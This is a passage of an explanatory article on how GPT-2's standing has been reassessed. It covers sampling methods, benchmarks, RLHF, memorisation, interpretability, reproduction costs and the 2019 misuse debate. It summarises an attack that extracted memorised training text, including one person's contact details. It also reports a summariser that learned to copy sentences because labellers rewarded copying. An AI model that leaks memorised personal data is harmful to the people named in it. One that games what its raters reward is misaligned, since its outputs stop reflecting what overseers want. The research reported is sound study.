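Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so it always picks "cat". Pure sampling draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, so it picks "moon" or "of" one time in ten. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words, here two, and divides their probabilities by their total of 75% so that they add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, p. If p is 85%, "cat" and "ball" are not enough at 75%, so the method also keeps "car", which brings the total to 90%.

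Top-k and nucleus sampling differ most when the model gives one word nearly all the probability or spreads it evenly. If "cat" had 96% and the other four words 1% each, top-k would still keep a second word, while nucleus sampling would keep only "cat". If all five words had 20%, top-k would keep two and discard three that were equally likely. Nucleus sampling would keep all five, because four of them total only 80%, which is below its threshold.

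GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and tens of thousands of them have tiny probabilities that add up. If unsuitable tokens share just 1% of the probability at each step, the chance that a passage of 200 tokens contains at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

GPT-2 then has to continue from the odd word, which makes further oddities more likely.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how much the rule for choosing each token matters. They gave the 762M version of GPT-2 the openings of web pages it had not trained on, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

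| Method | Repetitive passages | Perplexity of the text | HUSE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.38 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 | – |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 | – |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 95% | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.97 |

Beam search follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity on text it has written, and the best score is the one closest to that of human writing. A much lower score means the text is too predictable. HUSE combines people's ratings of how typical a passage seems with the model's probabilities to measure how hard it is to tell the model's passages from human ones.

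Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, ended in a loop almost three times out of four. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase is repeated, GPT-2 gives the next repetition a higher probability, so greedy decoding cannot get out of the loop. People regularly write something other than the most predictable word, perhaps because they avoid stating the obvious. The team therefore doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

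When GPT-2 was given the opening of the unicorn story, OpenAI's most famous sample, beam search made it repeat the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling made it write about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge". Someone who tested GPT-2 with only one of these methods could reasonably have concluded that it was broken.

Bad sampling explains little of the criticism in 2019, though. OpenAI had used top-k sampling with k at 40 for most of its printed samples, and at that setting fewer than 1% of the passages were repetitive. The text was still much more predictable than human writing, and the low HUSE score suggests that GPT-2 could have written more naturally than it did in OpenAI's samples. Nucleus sampling fixed this, and raising k to 640 nearly did too. Neither improved GPT-2's grasp of its subject. In a nucleus sample that began with stranded whales, GPT-2 seemed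 to confuse the whales with birds. The test passages were also too short to show whether a better sampling rule would stop a long article from wandering, which was reporters' most common complaint.

### What fine-tuning added

In 2019, OpenAI did not know how far fine-tuning could raise GPT-2's scores. Later experiments with arithmetic partly answer that question. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 on 808,000 multiplications and, separately, on grade-school maths word problems. Some versions learned to give only the answer, some to write out the intermediate steps first, and others to carry out the steps internally without writing them.

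| Model and method | 4-digit × 4-digit | 5-digit × 5-digit | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M), answer only | 76.2% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium, internal steps | 96.1% | 96.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium, written steps | 100% | 100% | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 Large (762M), answer only | 33.6% | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, written steps | 100% | 99.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4, a few examples in the prompt, written steps | 77.0% | 44.3% | 90.9% |

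Written steps help because GPT-2 does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. To multiply 917 by 412 and give only the answer, it has to work out the first digits of 377,804 without writing down any intermediate results. If it first writes 1,834, 9,170 and 366,800, which are 917 times 2, 10 and 400, it can read these numbers back and only has to add them.

The evidence suggests that the rise from 1.9% to 100% came from the later training rather than from an ability GPT-2 already had. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a related method, which trains a model on written steps and then removes them a few at a time until only the answer remains. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) applied this method to a tiny two-layer network with no earlier training. The network learned to multiply four-digit numbers, which it failed to do with ordinary fine-tuning,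 so the skill does not depend on anything GPT-2 had learned from its 40 gigabytes of text. For the word problems, the fine-tuning data included about 400,000 examples written by GPT-4, which did not exist in 2019.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. In *Seq-VCR* (2024), the smallest GPT-2 scored 0% on five-digit multiplication without written steps. It still scored 0% when the researchers added only blank "pause" tokens, which gave it more time to calculate, or changed only the training objective. With both changes, it did better than GPT-4 had done with written steps. A tester who had stopped after the first three attempts would have attributed the failure to the model rather than to the methods.

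The word problems are the best candidate for a real limit on what GPT-2 can do. Even with written steps, the score rose only from 40.7% for the smallest model to 44.8% for GPT-2 Large, less than half of GPT-4's score. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the model's internal states back into it instead of written words. *GTS* (2026), which repeats the set-up, identifies the model as GPT-2. Coconut raised accuracy from 16.5% to 34.1%, but written steps still did better. Someone may still find a better method, as happened with multiplication, but several years of trying have not brought GPT-2 near GPT-4 on these problems.

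### Two seconds on METR's chart

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, scored GPT-2 on a new measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-2's time horizon is two seconds, and that of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, is 110 minutes. In the trend METR fitted to the leading models, the time horizon doubles about every seven months.

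To get these figures, the team collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed people on most of them. They then ran the models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, so the model has an even chance of success on a task of length h. The number β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, for example, a model with a horizon of two seconds would have odds of 1 to 8, or an 11% chance, of succeeding on a 16-second task.

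The existing tasks took people a minute or more, which was too long to measure GPT-2, so Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 new ones that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Each is a single step in a programmer's work. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, where one of the files is called credentials.txt. Kwa and colleagues wrote the tasks before seeing how any model did on them, which protects against choosing tasks to fit the trend.

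Kwa and colleagues never ran GPT-2 on the other 104 tasks, which include fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 into a good chatbot. Models attempt these tasks through software that lets them run commands and read the results, and GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens is too small for this software. The team gave GPT-2 a zero on each task because their stand-in for GPT-3, a far stronger model, had scored zero on all of them. It is safe to assume that GPT-2 would fail tasks such as speeding up a program for graphics chips, and the team found that leaving the zeros out hardly changed the results.

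The short tasks raise more doubts than the zeros. Some are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the formula makes no allowance for guessing. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will get half of them right:

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

GPT-2's horizon is therefore probably a little too long. The human times are also not fully comparable. METR's own staff did the short tasks in a web program that stopped the clock when they answered, while contractors did most of the long ones in a set-up that adds a few seconds to tens of seconds. With that set-up, a two-second task could have counted as a ten-second one.

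METR has not retested GPT-2. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, but left out GPT-2 and some other old models, partly because running them would have meant rewriting the software. GPT-2's old score still marks the start of the long trend. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions that METR did retest fell by 35% and 57%, which gives some idea of how much an old score can change when the tasks change. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

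Equal steps on the chart also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also listed what any such score assumes, including that the tasks represent the ability people care about and that a single number can describe it. The first assumption fits GPT-2 poorly. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whereas GPT-2's admirers in 2019 were praising its prose, which METR did not test.

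### No official place on Epoch AI's scale

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability, which might seem fairer to a model that mostly wrote prose. A single benchmark can't place very different models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the scale, gives the example of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% although GPT-2 is much the better model. The method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark:

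score = σ(α × (C − D))

The number α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. For the paper, Epoch AI's team used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The public index launched without any model from before 2023, including GPT-2, because the older models had too few scores.

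A rough value is still possible, because the paper also links capability to METR's time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Two seconds is a thirtieth of a minute, which gives C ≈ 0.32. The paper's values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.60 and 2.65. Epoch AI calls a value on its index "an abstract number" until someone converts it back into test scores. The paper sets the zero of its scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, the filtered set of ambiguous sentences on which Melanie Mitchell had reported that GPT-2 scored 51%. A capability of 0.32 predicts a score of 58%, while the reported 51% would put GPT-2 at 0.04. Random guessing, which gets half of these two-way choices right, would be at 0. Near the bottom of the scale, WinoGrande therefore cannot distinguish a weak model from random guessing, and GPT-2's value depends almost entirely on which other tests are used to calculate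 it.

### How much better testing changed

Better testing of GPT-2 itself explains very little of the rise in its reputation. The word filter and "TL;DR:" were in the paper that announced the model, so its first readers could already take them into account. Better sampling made the prose more natural, but people had admired it from the start. The large gains in arithmetic came mostly from new training, after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had already changed how people saw GPT-2. METR's score of two seconds is, if anything, a lower estimate of GPT-2's usefulness than most reviewers gave in 2019. It gets attention because it is the first point in an upward trend that later models continued.

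Early readers probably underrated only one thing in GPT-2, prompting. In 2019 prompting produced little more than poor summaries, and it became widely useful only with GPT-3.

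## Research use, cheap copies and GPT-2's present standing

The smallest GPT-2, the 124M version, came last of the four sizes on every prediction test that OpenAI reported in 2019. Yet its page on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, lists 10,125,941 downloads in one month. Few people probably use it for its answers, since much better models are also free. Researchers use it because it is open, small and familiar from many earlier studies. Benchmark scores in 2019 did not measure these advantages, and those studies had not yet been done.

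### Training on people's choices

OpenAI staff were among the first to experiment on GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried to train the model for qualities that people can recognise but no simple formula can score, such as whether a passage sounds cheerful. Earlier work on learning from human choices had mostly used simple simulated environments.

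They started with the 774M version, after further training on novels. It read a short excerpt from a book and wrote four continuations of 24 tokens each, and a paid labeller picked the best one. The team then trained a second copy of GPT-2, the reward model, to give each continuation a number r that would predict these choices. The predicted chance that the labeller picks continuation b is

P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

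If the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the chances are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to write text that earned a high value of

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the adjusted model gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 × β. Without it, the model could drift into nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The method therefore needed a model that already wrote well, as GPT-2 did.

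After training on only 5,000 comparisons, the new model produced text that labellers preferred to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement.

Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers liked these summaries better than the ones people had written, but no better than the article's first three sentences. Copying was not quite what the researchers wanted, but the models learned it because labellers rewarded it. The researchers had told labellers to penalise mistakes and had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Some labellers may also have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

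OpenAI later used the same sequence of human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning in the work that led from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The public release of GPT-2 contributed little to this, because the team worked at OpenAI and would have had the model anyway. The code the team published runs only on the 124M version.

### Text that GPT-2 had memorised

Access mattered much more to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, most of whom worked outside OpenAI. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), they tested whether someone who can only query a model can extract passages of its training text. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on unseen text. Many researchers assumed from such small gaps that large models memorised very little, but a model with a small average gap can still memorise individual passages, so the team looked for these.

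*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* called GPT-2 "nearly a perfect target" for its attack. GPT-2's training pages came from the public web, so the attack could not expose anything secret. OpenAI had never published the full collection, so the researchers could not, even by accident, design the attack around passages they knew were in it. All sizes of GPT-2 were trained on the same text, so the researchers could also study the effect of size.

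The team generated a large number of texts in three ways and ranked them in six ways, mostly by comparing GPT-2's probabilities with some other estimate of how predictable the text was. Any decent model gives "four" a high probability after "one, two, three", but if GPT-2 gives a particular telephone number a high probability and another model does not, that number was probably in GPT-2's training data. The team took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 of the 1,800 were word-for-word copies of training text, and in the best combination 67 of 100 were.

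One passage that GPT-2 copied from its training data contained a person's name, address, email address, and telephone and fax numbers. GPT-2 had memorised some strings that appeared in only one training document. The larger versions scored higher on the tests of 2019 but also memorised more, a weakness that none of those tests could detect. Carlini and colleagues also found a memorised passage among the samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, so the problem was not limited to GPT-2.

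The attack recovered very little of the training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) puts the verified share at about 0.00001%. That looks too low, since 0.00001% of 40 gigabytes is only 4 kilobytes, hardly enough for 600 passages, but the true share must still be tiny. The 2023 paper also argues that earlier attacks had worked better than anyone could prove, because researchers without the training text could not recognise everything the models repeated. The 2020 experiment had this limit too, because the training text was withheld from the researchers to keep the test fair.

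### Taking apart the smallest model

In a third use of GPT-2, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined the internal workings of the 124M version to find out how it finishes a certain kind of sentence about two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Of the two names, the model gave the correct one the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

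A transformer passes information between words through parts called attention heads. The 124M model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the total of 144 is small enough to test every one. To test a head, the team ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John but replaced that head's output with its output for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the prediction depended on the head's original output. The team then looked for the heads that fed information to that one, working backwards through the network.

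They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. The main ones carry out a simple procedure:

1. Some heads notice that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

The team switched off every other head by replacing its output with an average, which removes the information about particular names. These 26 heads still kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. If the explanation is right and the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it favour the wrong name more often. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%.

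The account is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads took over and performance fell by only 5%. The team added these backup heads to the circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the difference was almost as large as the model's original preference for the right name. The team also left the network's other main components, which process each word separately, largely unexplained. A first look at the next larger GPT-2 suggested that its behaviour was more complex.

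Researchers have compared studying GPT-2 to biologists' use of model organisms, species they study closely in the hope of learning about others. GPT-2 appeals to them because it is far simpler than the systems people worry about, but it learned from real text and nobody designed it to be easy to understand. OpenAI also used GPT-2 this way in 2023, when it had GPT-4 write explanations of what GPT-2's individual neurons do.

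Researchers were still using the Mary and John sentences in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for internal signs that the 124M model is about to get one wrong, and cites the existing literature on the circuit as one reason for choosing the task. It reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. The earlier figure of 99.3% is consistent with this because it counted only whether "Mary" was more likely than "John". The model often assigns a higher probability to some other word than to either name, and in the 2022 study it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

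GPT-2's familiarity has started to cause problems as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) is about testing AI systems that do this kind of research themselves. It includes a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which names the groups of heads and explains their roles. The description also mentions the published study, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. A system that identifies the circuit in a test may therefore be recalling the published result rather than discovering it.

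### The price of another GPT-2

The usual estimate of what GPT-2 cost to train is $43,000. The sum was already circulating in 2019, when a user called sharemywin, in *Ask HN*, asked what a copy would cost. One reply quoted a calculation from Google's list price of $8 an hour for each of 32 TPU v3 units, running for a week:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

This figure covers one successful run of the largest model. Another commenter suggested multiplying it by 10 or 100 to allow for the experiments needed to find good settings. The figure also leaves out staff and the work of collecting the text, so it is a poor estimate of what the research cost OpenAI.

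In August 2019 a group at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, attributes it to two master's students with no experience in language modelling, who adapted existing code and collected their own web pages through Reddit links. It values the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. The copy had similar perplexities to OpenAI's model on most datasets. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had also trained a 1.5B model on hardware that Google lent him. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Neither project shows that a student could have afforded to train such a model without donated computing.

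Most of the later figures come from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, who has reproduced GPT-2 several times, each time more cheaply.

| Date | Model trained | Cost | Time on eight Nvidia chips | Compared with GPT-2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 124M | $20 | 90 minutes (A100) | – |
| July 2024 | 1,558M | $672 | 24 hours (H100) | Limited tests |
| October 2025 | nanochat | About $290 | 12 hours (H100) | – |
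| 29 January 2026 | nanochat, 24 layers | $73 | 3.04 hours (H100) | CORE: 0.2585 against 0.2565 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | $48 | 2.02 hours (H100) | CORE: 0.2571 against 0.2565 |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | About $40 | 1.65 hours (H100) | CORE |

The $20 figure is only for the smallest version, as Willison made clear in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). A week later, in *GPT-2 five years later*, he wrote that "a GPT-2 class LLM" could be trained for around $20, without giving a size. Readers could easily take this to mean the model that OpenAI had held back, which cost over 30 times as much to reproduce. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's July post, gives the price as $672 and adds that the evaluations were not comprehensive.

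From 2025 the figures refer to nanochat, Karpathy's kit for training small chatbots. Willison, in *nanochat*, reported that a 12-hour run slightly outperformed GPT-2. At $24 an hour, that run would cost $288. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy aimed to match the largest GPT-2 model's CORE score, which combines results from 22 benchmarks and is scaled so that random guessing gets about 0 and perfect answers get 1. He was no longer copying GPT-2, and used newer chips, a modified network, a different training procedure and better-filtered text. He calculated that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

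That is a fair estimate of how much cheaper it has become to reach a given score, though it compares a refined training recipe with a first attempt. Two models with the same CORE score can also have different strengths. The choice of training text alone can make a large difference to training time. The *nanochat* project page attributes the drop from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in March 2026 to a new dataset.

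Karpathy then used AI agents to reduce the time needed to beat GPT-2. They found about 20 improvements in two days and cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a time of 1.65 hours for 14 March. GPT-2 is a convenient target for such experiments because each attempt now takes only a couple of hours and the score to beat never changes.

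Training the small version of GPT-2 has become a hobby project. In 2026 a member of Hack Club, a network of young programmers, did it in about seven hours on two gaming graphics cards, as Hack Club's *GPT-2 124M Reproduction* describes.

### Downloads, courses and citations

The 10 million monthly downloads show that GPT-2 is still in heavy use, but they are not a count of its users. A program that fetches the model every time it runs can account for thousands of downloads, and software developers often choose a small, familiar model to test their code.

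Teaching material is a better guide to GPT-2's standing. Karpathy's four-hour lecture on rebuilding the 124M model had been viewed 1,021,788 times, according to Summify's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*. freeCodeCamp, which publishes programming tutorials, presents the GPT-2 paper as an important step towards modern language models. A DAIR.AI course begins its history of AI agents with GPT-2 and calls it "the baseline every later entry is measured against". The same page wrongly describes GPT-2 as using top-p (nucleus) sampling, which appeared only after the GPT-2 paper.

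Citation counts are much less useful here. Bau Lab's *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners for CS 7150*, a university course page from autumn 2023, lists 104,767 citations for Alec Radford, the paper's first author. Rankless' *Alec Radford* lists 322. Both totals cover several papers and neither is broken down by year, so they cannot show when interest in GPT-2 grew. OpenAI published the paper on its own website instead of in a journal, which may be one reason indexes handle it so badly.

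### Three meanings of "milestone"

People who call GPT-2 a milestone may mean that it was an important result, that later systems descend from it, or that it has been a valuable research tool. The evidence for these three claims emerged at different times.

The case that GPT-2 was an important research result was complete on the day OpenAI announced it. The model had set records at predicting text and showed the first signs of ability at tasks nobody had trained it to do. Anyone who denied its importance in 2019 was disagreeing about published figures that have not changed since.

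GPT-2's importance as an ancestor of later models depended on what OpenAI did next. The company reused the design in GPT-3 and used GPT-2 to develop a training method that it later applied to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had dropped this line of work in 2020, GPT-2 would have had the same scores, but far fewer later models would have been based on it. A reader in 2019 could have guessed that GPT-2 would matter in this way but could not have known.

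Hardly anyone judged GPT-2 as a research tool in 2019, so its later use in research did not reverse an early poor opinion. The version that became most useful for studying a model's internal workings had done worst on the tests. OpenAI had released that version on the first day, so the staged release did not delay work like Wang's, although Carlini's team needed the 1.5B model that came out in November. Another small, open model might have served as well, but once several groups had studied GPT-2 closely, anyone who chose a different model gave up the chance to compare results with theirs.

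## The warning about misuse and how it has been reread

OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It wrote about the risk tentatively in 2019, and over the next nine months it and its partners tested some of those fears. Most people now remember a stronger claim, that the model was "too dangerous to release", and some cite it as a false alarm when another company restricts a model.

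### What OpenAI wrote

In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and said that holding it back would only limit how many organisations did so at first and give people more time to discuss what such systems might do.

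Journalists introduced the word "dangerous" to describe GPT-2; OpenAI did not call it that in the announcement. A Zeus News post from the days after the announcement lists Wired's headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public" and one from the Guardian telling readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. By November, a Verge headline had attributed the phrase to the company, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019), though the article itself says only that experts had warned of malicious uses. In 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted OpenAI as having declared the model "too dangerous to release".

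The headlines had some basis, since OpenAI had withheld the full model for fear of misuse. But they left out OpenAI's doubts and made the warning sound as if it concerned only GPT-2, when OpenAI had written about large language models in general. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that when the team looked at GPT-2 they also saw "all the successors to it" that they could build by scaling it up. Part of the warning was therefore a forecast about later models, and GPT-2's own record cannot show whether that forecast was right.

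### The objections

Researchers objected at once. According to Zeus News, some prominent ones joked about the decision, while Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, led more serious criticism. Clark later sorted the complaints into three kinds. Some critics saw the partial release as strange marketing for a trinket, some as an offensive break with academic norms and with the "open" in OpenAI's name, and some as the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand.

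Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for full release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about bombs doesn't protect anyone from an explosion, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew this was possible. Photoshop lets anyone do the same, and Zhang thought it had done little harm because everyone has heard of it. He expected the same of text generators, so he wanted OpenAI to make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible. If the company insisted on a delay, he asked it to commit to a release date.

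Zhang also argued, less convincingly, that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. After Alec Radford pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, Zhang added a correction saying that the real ones were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories". The Photoshop argument does not depend on the samples, but it fits fake news better than spam or abuse. A flood of abusive messages can drive someone off a website even if they know a program wrote every one.

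Others objected that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because it was easy to copy. In August, OpenAI reported speaking with more than five groups that had replicated it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staged release was not very useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Clark replied that AI researchers would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research if they ever built artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI was creating one because their field had none.

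Vanya Cohen, who helped make a copy of the model called OpenGPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the original slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. He said large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. But when Solaiman and colleagues tested this, a detector based on RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, was consistently more accurate than one based on a GPT-2 of similar size. Researchers could train such a detector without having GPT-2, using the samples OpenAI had published in May. Cohen's criticism does apply to fine-tuning, which makes GPT-2's text harder to recognise, because until November outsiders without a partnership could study its effects only on the smaller versions.

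### Whether readers believed it

The best evidence on fake news comes from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. In an early survey, a person selected GPT-2's better articles, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

The selection made GPT-2 look better than its average output, so Kreps and McCain ran a second survey with unselected stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, starting from the first sentence of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers converted the sum of the three ratings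 to a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores next to the accuracy of a simple detector that OpenAI built, which uses only the words and word pairs in a text.

| Model | Credibility, 1–10 | Detector's accuracy, pure sampling | Detector's accuracy, top-k sampling (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | – | 88% | 97% |
| 355M | 6.07 | – | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 74% | 93% |

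The credibility score is the sum of three ratings from 1 to 4, minus 2, which puts it on a 10-point scale. The largest model's score of 6.91 therefore corresponds to an average rating of 2.97 out of 4, and the 355M model's 6.07 to an average of 2.69. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the 1.5B model, since the 774M model was already public and the larger model's text seemed only slightly more credible.

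This is reasonable, but the stories all began with the same sentence, and the second survey had no real article for comparison. The readers' comments may be more revealing than the averages. One person noticed that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others noticed mistakes but still found the story plausible. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. This counts against Zhang's hope that public awareness would be enough, at least in 2019, when few people had heard of such programs.

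### Whether anyone could detect it

OpenAI's better detector, the one based on RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text. In this test half the texts were by GPT-2 and half were web pages, so guessing would score 50%. On a real website, machine-written posts might be much rarer. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 posts, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind. It will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones. The share of flagged posts that a machine really wrote is then

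95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

At 99.9% accuracy the share would be about 91%. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.99%.

The 95% figure also depends on the text used to train the detector. Detectors trained only on top-k samples did no better than guessing on text from pure sampling. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut another detector's accuracy to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that websites would also have to rely on other signs, such as how fast an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address.

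### The extremist text

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. They gave each copy the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, and joined four outputs into one text. They produced about 50 texts this way with each copy, then identified which words were distinctive and tested whether a program could sort the texts by ideology.

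The texts mostly fell into clear groups and used the vocabulary of their sources, but there were lapses. For example, the copy fine-tuned on white supremacist material produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, probably because one of the manifestos states arguments against Christianity to refute them. GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of the texts from the fine-tuned models. But it almost never flagged human writing by mistake, so even a few flags on one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

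The experiment showed that someone with moderate technical skill could produce text in an extremist style, but it did not measure whether such text would persuade anyone. Word counts cannot measure persuasion, and the Middlebury team had planned a survey of readers but not yet run it. The anarchist sample they printed reads much like an ordinary newspaper column on income inequality.

### "No strong evidence of misuse so far"

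OpenAI also looked for people who were misusing GPT-2. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and talked to security experts and officials. It found people discussing misuse, mainly for spam and phishing, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to fading press attention. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to misuse the model. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest model.

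The search was well suited to finding amateurs, who tend to talk in public. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI also looked mainly for plans and code. If someone had posted GPT-2's text under false names, the detectors of the time could easily have missed it.

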